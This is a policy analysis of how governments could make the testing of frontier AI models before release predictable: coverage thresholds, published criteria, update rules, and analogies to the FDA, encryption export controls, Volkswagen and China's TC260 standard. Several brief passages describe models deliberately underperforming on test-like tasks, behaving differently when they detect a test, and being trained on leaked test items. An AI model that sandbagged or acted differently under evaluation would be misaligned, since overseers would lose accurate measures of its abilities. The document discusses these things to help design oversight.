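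Her other explanation is that neither side knew what an application should contain or how the FDA would assess it. Between 2008 and 2010 the agency published guidelines for four groups of heart devices, and average review times fell in all four.

| Device | Months before guidelines | Months after | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-eluting stents | 15.4 | 8.8 | 9 |
| Intravascular stents | 13.5 | 8.0 | 42 |
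| Heart valves | 11.8 | 9.0 | 6 |
| Catheter ablation devices | 14.3 | 9.4 | 7 |

Stern then matched each of these devices with two similar ones from product codes without guidelines. On her most cautious estimate, the guidelines were associated with a 6.1-month, or 41%, fall in approval times. The published version, *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), also reports that guidelines meaningfully reduced approval times.

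The estimate rests on few cases, since firms submitted only 15 of the 64 applications after the guidelines came out. The FDA also chose which devices to write guidelines for, and matching can correct only for differences that Stern could measure. Finally, the recent applications that already have a decision tend to be the fast ones. Stern cut off her main data at 2007 for that reason, but the applications submitted after the guidelines were still the later ones, so the same bias may exaggerate the fall.

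Stern measured how long reviews took, not how much that time varied. Her result is therefore good evidence that clear criteria can shorten reviews, but only indirect evidence that they make the end date easier to predict. She did not address whether the FDA strikes the right balance between speed and safety.

AI testing has the same kind of uncertainty. Testers have no settled protocol, and a new capability may call for a new kind of test. The first developer to reach that capability is likely to wait while officials work out what they want to know, as device pioneers did. The size of Stern's effect does not apply to AI, because a 30-day window cannot be shortened by six months. AI testers also can't wait as long as the FDA did before writing guidelines. The FDA received its first application for a drug-eluting stent in 2002 and published guidelines in 2008, by which time it had cleared four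 such stents. AI guidelines that took six years would describe models that hardly anyone still used. Testing AI also carries a risk that testing stents does not, because a developer could train a model on leaked test items.

Regulators can also help firms plan by publishing their past review times. From January 2028, every body that certifies medical devices in the EU must publish its median time from application to certificate, according to *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*. A median is a start, but it can hide the slow reviews that matter most for planning. The median is 10 days in the invented country, even though one review in ten takes 50 days.

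### What OpenAI and Anthropic propose

The two companies whose releases the government disrupted in June 2026 both published proposals for federal law that month. Both want the law to focus on the most capable models and require outside scrutiny of them, but they disagree about whether the government should be able to stop a release.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) asks Congress to make CAISI permanent. Once CAISI has enough staff and equipment, the most capable models would have to go through its evaluation before public release. CAISI would examine a model's capabilities, safeguards and remaining risk. The law would set a time limit, after which the developer could release the model even if CAISI had not finished. It would also set clear thresholds for when an updated version needs a new evaluation, which matters to a company that updates its models often.

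Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block a release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, then publish the findings and its response to them. As a commercial penalty for avoiding evaluation, OpenAI proposes that federal agencies be required to refuse frontier systems that have not undergone a recognised one.

Six weeks later Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, made the company's case for predictability more directly in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. He wrote that labs going through government tests had learned the need for "a consistent and repeatable approach". He accepted that the government had to start testing before its framework was complete, but warned that an "undefined federal process" would not produce a coherent system.

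In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) argues that there should ultimately be a way to "block or deter" the deployment of models that pose significant catastrophic risks. It offers several designs and says there is much room for debate. In one, an agency could act on four grounds:

- The developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluations.
- The evaluator was not sufficiently independent or qualified.
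- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
- The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on deploying further models until the developer fixes the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Anthropic also lists ways to restrain the agency. Lawmakers could make it go to court for any remedy, bar it from acting on its own assessment of risk, and require it to hold equally capable models to the same standards.

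Anthropic names four risks that developers would have to test for: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. It does not say what test result would amount to a "significant risk", so developers would not know what result they needed to pass. Its proposals for developers also set no time limit on a government review before release. Much of the outside scrutiny would instead follow a regular cycle, with evaluators reviewing risk reports that developers publish at least every six months. That could reduce a developer's wait before launch, but leaves it exposed to a penalty afterwards.

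Under OpenAI's plan, a developer may go ahead if CAISI runs out of time, which makes the launch date easier to forecast. Under Anthropic's, giving an independent evaluator too little time could itself be a violation. That gives developers a reason to start outside evaluation early, which would also help them plan, but it provides no fixed date by which they can be sure of an answer.

Developers also disagree about state law. OpenAI wants a comprehensive federal law to override state laws on the same frontier risks, leaving one set of rules. Anthropic would accept that only if the federal law were at least as strong as its own proposals.

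Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI have said less about the rules they want. The CAISI agreements and the White House Accord that some of them have signed do not show whether the companies would accept a legal deadline or a government veto. Open-weight developers have even more at stake in these rules, because they cannot recall a model if officials object after its release.

### Whether the rules favour the largest companies

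A company's interest in a rule is a good reason to check its argument but doesn't make the argument wrong. Device makers complained about the FDA in much the same way. *FDA Impact on U.S. Medical Technology Innovation* (2010), a survey of more than 200 companies, called the agency's processes "unpredictable, inefficient, and expensive". That complaint combines a wish for clearer rules with a wish for cheaper ones. Stern's results, based on the FDA's own records, support the part about clarity.

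Public, precise rules can still favor the large companies that help write them. OpenAI was helping to shape the federal framework in July, according to Lehane, and Anthropic is drafting its jailbreak scale with other large companies. A rule could, for example, require security measures that these companies already have and a small lab can't afford. Anthropic's proposal would spare small labs much of this cost because it would apply only to developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on research and development.

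Stern's dissertation also examines how interested parties might influence a review through FDA advisory committees. Committee members with financial ties to industry were 18% more likely to vote for a new device. Surprisingly, the pattern came from votes for competitors' products rather than products of the firms that paid the members. One explanation is that the first approval clears the way for later devices, including those from the firm that paid the member. Stern calls the analysis preliminary and notes that these members may simply be more optimistic about medical technology.

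Publishing the rules tends to help firms that come later. A pioneer learns what the regulator wants by going through review, and publication shares that knowledge with everyone else. In Stern's data, small private firms without a large parent made up 10% of pioneers and 19% of followers on one of her three definitions. The gap was in the same direction on the other two, though the statistical evidence for it was weak. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745*, a study of medical software in Europe, likewise found that a lack of knowledge can keep firms out of the market, especially start-ups. In AI, the largest developers usually go through review first, and if the rules stay secret, they keep what they have learned to themselves.

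On 9 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology and 26 other groups asked President Trump to publish the framework. They warned that sharing it only with the largest AI companies could entrench those companies' models and "enable regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control over its own regulator. They also argued that Congress needs to see the framework while writing laws on the same subject. The signatories included the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the progressive Public Citizen, so support for publication doesn't depend on a shared view of how strict the rules should be.

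The letter does not measure the harm to smaller labs, and many of them may have no model that the framework covers. But the unequal access is well documented.

The best argument for secrecy is that a published framework could show attackers what the government checks and what it misses. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* makes this argument and says the coalition did not engage with it. That is a little unfair, since the coalition accepted that the government might need to withhold some parts for national security. It asked for the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. Knowing who conducts the review and how long it takes would be of little use to an attacker, as The Next Web also observes.

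The Next Web suggests that briefing open-source developers would resolve most of the competition problem. Briefings would help the developers who were invited, but not a company founded a month later or customers trying to judge when a model will arrive.

### Customers and the public

Five members of the U.S. Senate (2026) argued in a letter to the administration on 3 August that if cloud providers, businesses, infrastructure operators and allies can't predict whether they will keep access to American models, "they will plan around that uncertainty". These customers might avoid building American models into critical work, or adopt Chinese ones as a hedge. Dixit and Pindyck's theory would predict this behaviour, because rebuilding a system around a model is costly to undo.

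The senators' evidence for a shift to Chinese models is weaker. They noted that one Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Investors may have expected customers to switch, but the price rise does not show that any did. The senators also cited a company that, while responding to a break-in by OpenAI's models, used a Chinese model for forensic work because American models' safeguards made them refuse to help. The senators suggest that developers may be making safeguards too strict because they can't tell what the government wants.

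They asked for a public process, decision timelines, and a way for companies to submit technical evidence and appeal. They also asked how the government would ensure consistent treatment of developers with comparable models. Consistent treatment would benefit a customer choosing between two suppliers as much as the suppliers themselves.

Customers also gain from testing, even when it delays a product. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2015) compared medical devices in the United States and the EU, where testing requirements were lighter. Testing made it slower and more expensive to bring a device to market, but reduced buyers' uncertainty about quality. In the paper's model, American policy came close to the best balance, while the EU could have benefited from more testing. Testing could similarly help a hospital or bank that buys an AI model understand what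 it can do and how it fails, but only if the testers share their findings.

Some people want government review for reasons that have little to do with schedules. In May, more than 60 people affiliated with Trump, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, urged the White House to require a review of the most powerful models before release. The Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026) quotes their objection to "unelected elites" experimenting on the public. A timetable that suited developers but gave testers too little time to find serious problems would not satisfy them.

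People who defend computer networks also care about the date, because they want to repair weaknesses before a model that can find them becomes widely available. If they have planned on 30 days, a review that ends after 10 is bad for them, even though the developer would welcome it. A fixed date known in advance would give them time to finish the repairs.

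## Deciding which models are covered, and saying so early

A developer can plan for a review only if it knows one is coming. Depending on what the coverage rule measures, the developer may find out before it starts training, after testing the finished model, or when an official sends it a letter.

### Compute, capability and designation

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. The EU AI Act sets its threshold for systemic risk at 10²⁵ operations, and SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier developers, uses 10²⁶. Crossing either threshold brings duties such as evaluating the model or publishing reports on it. A testing regime could use the same kind of threshold, though crossing these two does not automatically lead to a government test. A government can instead cover models that show a certain capability, or let officials decide model by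 model.

| Coverage rule | When the developer learns the answer | Dangerous models it can miss | Harmless models it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Small, efficient models and models with strong later training | Large models that are no longer remarkable |
| Measured capability | After testing | Models whose abilities the testers fail to bring out | Models that saw the test items in training |
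| Case-by-case designation | On notice from an official | Models that officials overlook | Models that officials misjudge |

The American order combines a capability threshold with designation by the NSA Director.

Compute is easy to predict because a developer has to book the chips. Suppose it reserves 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and expects to run them at 40% of that speed. Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and reach 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days. Reaching 10²⁶ would take ten times as many chips or ten times as long. The developer can check the figure against the model's design, since training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, of training data. Training a model with 300 billion parameters on 5.6 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10²⁵ operations. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for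 the European Commission by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), recommends that developers report both estimates, so that a large gap would alert officials to a mistake or a false figure.

Training compute is a much weaker guide to danger. According to Erben and colleagues, it correlates weakly with a model's average performance over many tasks and does not reliably predict performance on any one task. That is a serious weakness for a regime concerned with one ability, such as attacking computer networks. Two models with the same training compute could differ greatly in that ability if one developer trained its model on far more security work.

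Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. If the compute needed for a certain level of hacking skill halved every year, a level that took 4 × 10²⁵ operations in 2024 would take 10²⁵ in 2026 and 5 × 10²⁴ in 2027, which is below the European threshold.

Developers can also add abilities after the main training run with little extra compute. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used only about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on the later training that improved its reasoning. Giving a model more computing time for each answer can also improve its performance without adding to its training compute. A developer could stop the main training run just below the threshold and make up the difference in these ways.

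A fixed compute threshold also covers more models as training compute grows, so it can come to include many ordinary models while still missing a small, dangerous one. The training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, and at that rate it rises tenfold in about a year and a half. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI Act* that tens of models would probably pass the European threshold within months.

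Capability tests measure something closer to the risk, but a developer can't get a final result until it has trained the model. By then it has spent months on training and may have announced a launch. It can get some warning by testing partly trained versions if it knows the threshold and how the government will run the test. Even then, the developer and the government may get different results. Testers who give a model poor tools or too few attempts will underestimate it, and a model may later gain abilities from software that others build around it.

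Designating models individually gives developers the least warning, but it lets officials act on things a fixed rule leaves out, such as a surprising result from a small model or the number of businesses that depend on a model. It works best as an exception to a fixed rule. If officials decide every case individually, developers can only guess from past decisions, and if the process is secret, they may not know what those decisions were.

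### The European procedure

The EU uses compute to create a presumption, which the developer can challenge. The European Commission's *Article 52* page and its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out the steps. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, though they do not bind developers and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

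The developer estimates a model's total training compute before the large pre-training run, which builds the model's general abilities. If the total exceeds 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning they match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A developer whose estimate is below this threshold must keep counting compute, because later training could take the model over it.

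The developer must then notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks of the model crossing the compute threshold or the developer learning that it will. Since developers plan their compute in advance, the two weeks can begin before training does. The notification includes the compute estimate to two significant figures, for example 2.3 × 10²⁵, and an explanation of how the developer calculated it.

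Erben and colleagues propose that a company send a first notice once it has decided how much compute to use, typically three to four weeks before training. The company would report more fully when training ends and again when the model is final. Officials could use the first notice to plan their work but would learn little from it about the risk, since there would be no model to examine.

With its notification, the developer may argue that its model is an exception. It has to supply the evidence, which can include benchmark results or, for an unfinished model, forecasts of them. The European Commission also advises giving details such as the model's architecture, training data and expected use of tools. The developer can't rely on its safeguards to escape classification because, in the Commission's view, even strong filters only help manage systemic risks that the model still poses.

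If the Commission intends to reject the argument, it must first send the developer a draft decision and let the developer see the Commission's file and respond. The final decision must give reasons. But Article 52 sets no deadline for that decision, and the developer has to meet the additional duties in the meantime. If the Commission accepts the argument, those duties end when it informs the developer. If the facts later change substantially, the developer must notify the Commission again, and the Commission can then reverse its decision.

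The Commission can also designate a model below the compute line, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists, using criteria listed in an annex to the Act. The additional duties begin when the developer receives the decision. After six months, the developer can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again. A developer that crossed the compute line and failed to notify the Commission is in a worse position, because its duties date from the crossing and it may face a fine.

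Finally, the Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. Such a list helps customers, and it also helps developers see how the Commission has treated models like theirs.

A developer whose model is well above 10²⁵ can tell early, and with fair certainty, whether it is covered. The outcome is less predictable just above the threshold, because "the most advanced models" change as the field advances. The European Commission says it doesn't treat high-impact capabilities as a fixed level and will consider how far a model exceeds the threshold. A developer with a model at 2 × 10²⁵ may have a good case that the model has fallen behind the leading ones, but it has to prepare for the full duties while it waits for a decision.

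Raising the compute threshold would settle many of these cases. Erben and colleagues recommend 10²⁶ because they think compute thresholds work best for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Developers of older or ordinary models would not need a rebuttal, and officials would have few enough models to examine properly. However, more of the small but dangerous models would be covered only by designation, so their developers would get less warning.

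### What key lengths told encryption exporters

American export controls on encryption show how a government can publish a simple threshold and keep its technical knowledge secret. A cipher scrambles data with a secret key, and each bit added to the key doubles the work of trying every possible key. A software company could compare its product's key length with the export rules without knowing which ciphers the NSA could break or how quickly.

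In the early 1990s, the government gave quick export approval to mass-market software that used certain ciphers with keys of up to 40 bits. Companies often sold a 128-bit version at home and a 40-bit version abroad. From the start of 1997, they could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop key recovery, a way for the authorities to obtain a user's key. The government dropped that condition for 56-bit products at the end of 1998, and in January 2000 it let companies export retail products of any key length to most of the world after a one-time technical review.

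A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possible values as a 40-bit key, so these were large changes. Under the Commerce Department's control list, controls on the most common type of cipher still begin at 56 bits, although exceptions now let companies export most commercial products above that level.

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework*, proposes a "bit-length equivalent for AI". Officials would publish the level of compute or capability that triggers a review and keep their own attack tests classified. The encryption rules support the proposal in one respect, because they show that a government can publish where its controls begin without publishing how it assesses products. But the published number was of limited help to exporters above it, who often needed a licence and still had to wait for officials to decide.

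The comparison is weaker when it comes to what the two numbers measure. A company chose its exact key length before it wrote the product, and for a sound cipher that length determined how long an attacker would need to try every key. A developer also chooses its training compute, but the amount doesn't determine how well the model can break into a network. A threshold based on hacking skill would track the danger more closely, but a developer could no longer tell from its own plans whether its model would be covered.

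Technical progress also pushes the two thresholds in opposite directions. Faster computers made a 40-bit key easier to break, so the government could allow somewhat longer keys and still read as much as before. More efficient training makes a model trained with 10²⁵ operations more dangerous over time, which is a reason to lower the AI threshold. But Erben and colleagues point out that society may adapt to a capability and that a testing body can examine only so many models, which are both reasons to raise it. An AI regulator therefore has to decide whether to track a fixed level of danger or the leading models of the day before it can tell which way to move the threshold.

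The export limits also led companies to build weaker products, with lasting effects. In 2015, researchers showed that attackers could make some modern browsers and websites fall back on the weak keys that companies had once used for export. A compute limit could similarly lead a developer to train a model just below it. The government might not mind if that model were less capable, but the developer could train more efficiently and match the capability of a model above the limit, and nobody would test it.

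### When an updated model needs a new test

Developers keep changing their models after release, so a coverage rule also has to address updates. OpenAI wants the law to set clear thresholds for re-evaluation but doesn't suggest any. Requiring a new review for every change could keep a company that updates its model monthly in review all year, while requiring none would soon leave the government with results for a version that has been replaced.

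European law treats everything a developer builds on the same large pre-training run as one model, before and after release. An update therefore doesn't require a new notification, though the developer must keep assessing the risks, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions. Treating updates as the same model makes planning easier, but it would be a poor way to decide when to test again, because a year of further training could greatly improve a model's hacking ability without legally making it a new model.

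A company that modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than one-third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵. Training a model to stop refusing harmful requests takes a tiny fraction of that. One of six outside studies listed by the European Commission (2025) looks instead at whether a modified model behaves differently, which is closer to what a tester needs to know.

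The FDA has developed a useful method for reviewing changes to medical devices in advance. A maker normally needs a new review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, American law has let it submit a predetermined change control plan. Under the agency's guidance for devices that use AI, the plan describes the intended changes, explains how the maker will carry out and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission.

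Take software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. The plan might let the maker retrain it on images from new scanners, as long as it still finds at least 90% of strokes in a separate set of scans. Extending the software to look for tumours would require a new review.

A developer and a testing body could agree on a similar plan when they first test a model. The plan could allow safeguard fixes and changes to tone, speed and languages. It would require the developer to run an agreed cyber test before each update and report the score. The model would need a new review if its score rose by more than a set margin, if the developer gave it powerful new tools, or if further training used more than a set amount of compute.

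The plan should compare each new version of a model with the last one the government tested. Suppose the tested version succeeds at 40% of the tasks, and the plan allows a rise of 5 percentage points before a new review. If each monthly update adds 3 points, the second one reaches 46% and needs a review. If the plan compared each version only with the one before, the model could reach 76% after a year without a new review.

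The margin also has to allow for chance. On a test of 100 independent tasks, a model whose true success rate is still 40% will score above 45% about one time in eight. With 400 tasks, the chance falls to about one in fifty. A plan could also let the developer repeat the test after a narrow failure, but it should fix the number of repeats in advance so that the developer can't keep trying until it gets the score it wants.

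Changes to safeguards need their own rule. A developer that discovers a jailbreak should be able to block it the same day, because waiting for a tester would leave the public exposed. Loosening a filter, however, can increase risk even if the underlying model stays the same. The plan could let the developer tighten safeguards freely but require a new safeguard test before the developer relaxes them beyond an agreed point.

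The FDA's method doesn't transfer completely to AI models. The agency authorises a device for a stated use, so it can usually tell when a change goes beyond that use. A general-purpose model has no single stated use, and training meant to improve ordinary programming may also improve its ability to find security flaws. The FDA can also inspect a maker's records, but a voluntary testing body would have to rely on the developer's reports unless its agreement with the developer gave it a right to check them, for example by testing some updates without warning.

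### A public screen followed by a capability test

A government can get most of the predictability of compute and much of the accuracy of testing by screening models by compute first and then testing those it flags. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends using compute as a first filter to decide which models get closer scrutiny, and gives capability thresholds a separate role. De Mooy likewise wants a published screen alongside tests for dangerous capabilities, and argues that developers should be able to predict before training ends whether their models will face review.

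Suppose the published screen is 10²⁶ operations. A developer that plans to cross it notifies the testing body before training and books a short capability test for when the model is ready. If the model scores below a published threshold, the testing body tells the developer that the model needs no further review. If it scores above the threshold, the full review begins. The developer doesn't know the result in advance, but it knows early that there will be a test and can schedule staff and chips around it.

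The short test would also save the government work. Imagine that 40 models a year cross the screening threshold and six of them have a dangerous ability. If the test correctly flags nine in ten of the dangerous models and wrongly flags one in ten of the others, about nine of the 40 would go on to full review, and the test would miss a dangerous model about once every 20 months. Lowering the score that triggers full review would reduce that risk but send more harmless models to full review.

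The compute screen would miss small models with dangerous abilities. To help catch them, the government could publish a set of practice tasks and require notice from any developer whose model scores above a stated level, whatever its training compute. Developers would find out later than under the compute screen that their model is covered, but still from their own results. The government could also designate other models, giving developers written reasons and a chance to respond, as in Europe. That would bring back some uncertainty, but only for developers whose models fall below both published thresholds.

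Developers may object that the design adds a step for models that turn out to be harmless. It does, and the burden grows as more models cross the screening threshold, so the government would have to keep the first test short and revisit the threshold. A developer with a weak model could also ask to skip the test, as developers can in the EU, but preparing the argument might take as long as the test.

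A developer might also try to avoid the screen by splitting its training into stages or using a large model to train a smaller one, so the rule would have to define which computation counts towards the total. Erben and colleagues would count all computation that directly contributes to changing the parameters of the released model, with listed exceptions. They warn that any definition will encourage designs that technically comply but avoid its purpose, so the rule would need regular revision.

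Open-weight models need a stricter version of the second stage because they can't be recalled, and anyone who downloads one can train it further to remove its safeguards. The first test would therefore have to include an attempt to remove the safeguards this way, and the developer would need to know before training the model how much time this would add.

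## Publishing the criteria without giving away the test

Once a developer knows that its model is covered, it needs to know how testers will judge the model. A government can name only a risk area, such as cyber attacks, or it can also publish the threat scenario, the test method, the threshold and finally the test items. More detail helps an honest developer prepare, but at some point it also helps cheats and attackers.

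### What each detail gives away

Naming the risk areas, such as hacking or biological weapons, reveals little to attackers because large developers already publish lists of the dangers they test for. Developers can use the government's list to decide which specialists to hire and which tests to build first.

A threat scenario describes who might cause harm with a model, and how. One government might worry that a criminal with no training will break into a hospital's network, while another might worry that a foreign intelligence service will find unknown flaws in well-defended systems. Both would name cyber attacks as the risk area, but the first would test how much a model helps a beginner, and the second would test whether it finds flaws that experts miss. A developer that guessed the wrong scenario could spend months on tests that told it little about its likely result. Publishing a scenario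 helps attackers only if it is too specific. Mentioning a hospital network is harmless, but naming a make of equipment that the government can't yet protect would point attackers to a target.

The scoring rule alone can change a test result a great deal. Suppose a model completes a task in 20% of its attempts. Testers who report the average will give it 20%. Testers who make ten attempts and count any success as a pass will probably pass it, because the chance of ten failures in a row is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A developer that doesn't know which rule the testers use can't reproduce their result.

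Publishing every detail of the method has its own risks. If all tests look alike, a developer can build a product that recognises them. In a safeguard test, a list of attempted jailbreaks would show attackers which ones the testers haven't tried. Testers can withhold these details and still publish the number of attempts, the tools and the scoring rule.

A developer that knows both the method and the threshold can run its own version of the test and estimate its chance of passing. A dishonest developer can aim for a score just below the threshold, for example by training its model to do badly on tasks that resemble the test. But a developer whose model is far above the threshold has a reason to hide the model's ability whether or not it knows exactly where the threshold is.

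People may also infer from a threshold what the government can cope with. Many concluded from the 40-bit limit on encryption exports that the NSA could read messages encrypted with 40-bit keys. The same inference would be vaguer for AI, because an attacker can't learn from a success rate on a secret test network which real networks are weak.

Test items are the most dangerous part to publish, and developers need them least. A few examples will show an honest developer how hard the tasks are and how strictly testers mark them. A testing body can publish tasks it no longer uses, as exam boards publish old papers, and write new ones for the next model.

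### Why testers keep the tasks secret

Published tests often end up on the web, where developers collect text to train their models. To measure how much this inflates scores, Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote more than 1,000 new maths problems to match a well-known public set (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, 2024). Some families of models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones, though many of the most capable models showed little sign of memorisation.

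Government testers could use the same comparison to catch cheating. They would publish one set of tasks, keep another of equal difficulty secret, and test models on both. If a model solved 60% of 400 public tasks but only 45% of 400 secret ones, chance would be very unlikely to explain the gap.

Some tasks are also dangerous in themselves. A set of hard questions about making a pathogen more infectious, with the correct answers marked, would be a study guide for someone trying to do it. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* says that detailed cybersecurity benchmarks could help malicious actors evaluate or improve their own systems. A developer can also use a simulated network with automatic scoring to train a model, by letting the model attack it thousands of times and rewarding whatever works.

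Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, which is another reason to keep the details of a test environment private.

These reasons apply much less to the general criteria in the White House's unpublished framework. Campus Technology notes that customers will not know which tests the government performed, what counted as a pass, or how one model compares with another. Customers could learn all of this without seeing the test tasks.

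### Volkswagen and the published driving test

Volkswagen's diesel cars show how a company can cheat when it knows a test procedure in full. In the American emissions test, a car ran on rollers in a laboratory and followed a published pattern of speeds while regulators measured its exhaust against a published limit. According to a notice of violation that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued in September 2015, software in the cars tracked the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. When these matched the test, the car ran its emissions controls fully. On the road it turned them down and emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide contained such software.

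The official test had missed this for years. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University put measuring equipment in three diesel cars, drove them on ordinary roads, and found that the two Volkswagens far exceeded the limit. California's regulator investigated, and the company eventually confessed.

Regulators kept the limit public and added tests. A week after its notice, the EPA told car makers that it would keep the published laboratory test and add tests under other conditions that drivers might meet in normal use. The EU added a road test, which it had begun preparing before the scandal, and applied it to new car models from September 2017. The rules for the road test are public. The trip lasts 90 to 120 minutes and is divided roughly equally between town, country and motorway driving. But traffic makes every trip different, so software can't look for one fixed pattern of speeds.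 A later EU law let the European Commission check cars already on sale and fine makers up to €30,000 for each car that breaks the rules.

An AI testing body could do much the same. It could publish the kind of network it uses and the score that counts as dangerous, then change the layout, the names and the planted flaws for each test. It could also retest some models after release. Outsiders would find it harder to help than they did with cars, though. Anyone with the right equipment could measure a Volkswagen's exhaust, but the public version of an AI model has safeguards that hide some of what it can do.

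Companies can also design for a published test without breaking any law. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, began crashing the driver's front corner of cars into a barrier. Four years later it ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good driver's-side ratings, and only one would have earned a good rating there too. Publishing the original test had still made drivers safer, and the Institute responded to the gap by rating the passenger's side as well.

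The results of American crash tests are also public. The Associated Press contrasts AI testing with the work of the federal road safety agency, which analyses its crash data, shares it with the public and uses it to set national standards.

### China's published pass marks

China has published more numerical criteria for AI testing than the other governments described here. In February 2024, a national standards committee, TC260, issued *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003). It lists 31 risks and specifies how many test questions companies are to write, how many to use and what score to reach.

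| What the company tests | Size of question bank | Sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers contain any of the 31 risks | At least 2,000 questions | At least 1,000 questions for each checking method | At least 90% of answers free of all the risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500 | At least 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 500 | At least 300 | No more than 5% refused |
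| Training data, checked by hand | None | At least 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | None | At least 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |

The company has to check its model's answers by hand, with a list of keywords and with a classifier. Each check needs its own sample of 1,000 questions and has to reach 90%. The company should update its question banks at least once a month.

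Most of the risks concern what a model might write. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", including incitement to subvert state power, and nine are forms of discrimination. The rest include infringing copyright, revealing personal information and giving unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medicine. The questions a model should answer cover China's political system, history and culture, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse anything political. TC260 also tells companies to watch for models that could write malware or help create biological weapons, but sets no test or pass mark for either. China's pass marks therefore show how published thresholds work in practice, but they are little help in choosing a threshold for hacking.

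The tests are part of a registration procedure. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, explain that providers of generative AI services file with the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and separately file their algorithms with the central office. Registration is compulsory for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Under TC260-003, a company may assess itself or hire someone else to do it, and it submits the assessment report when it files. The people responsible for the company, the safety assessment and the legal assessment must sign the report if the company assesses itself.

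A company that misses a requirement can still file a report. It has to explain the failure and may argue that some other measure makes its service equally safe. The report's overall conclusion can be that the company has "partially met" the requirements. TC260 does not specify what the regulator will do with such a report, so a company just below a pass mark can't tell from the document whether it will have to wait.

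A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. In *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China put the 90% requirement in the main text and moved the question bank sizes, sample sizes and pass marks for refusals to an appendix "for reference". They also merged the keyword and classifier checks into one software check. ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* describes the standard as largely a copy of the 2024 document with a higher status. The standard is recommended but not legally binding, and practice sometimes differs from it.

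The 2025 text also suggests that companies use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then test it again. This is a sensible way to fix problems, but the standard's testing rules do not require companies to use fresh questions for the final assessment. A model trained on the same questions could score 95% on them and do much worse on others.

Perhaps for that reason, Chinese officials don't rely only on companies' own scores. According to ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, registering a large model involves several cycles of direct testing by the authorities, whereas the older registration of algorithms is largely a formality. A company can work out whether it meets the published numbers, but it can't tell from them how its model will do on the officials' questions or how many cycles it will face.

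Scholars disagree about what kind of procedure this is. ChinaTalk quotes Angela Huyue Zhang's account that many firms only have to register their security assessments, and Matt Sheehan's view that regulators began to treat registration more like licensing. The pass marks are the same on either view, but a company needs to know whether an official can still keep its service off the market after it meets them.

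The evidence on waiting times is thin. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) reports that 48 new services completed the filing procedure in January and February 2026. This suggests that approval is common, but the count excludes companies that failed, gave up or were still waiting. Tech Jack Solutions, in a commercial guide, estimates that the procedure takes three to six months and includes two rounds of review. Even if that estimate is right, a company planning a launch would face three months of uncertainty about the date. The published pass marks have probably made applications easier to prepare, but there is little evidence that they have made the date or outcome of approval predictable.

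### Europe lets developers draw the line

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, leaves the thresholds to developers. Signing it is voluntary and gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, which is for providers of models with systemic risk, names four areas they must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

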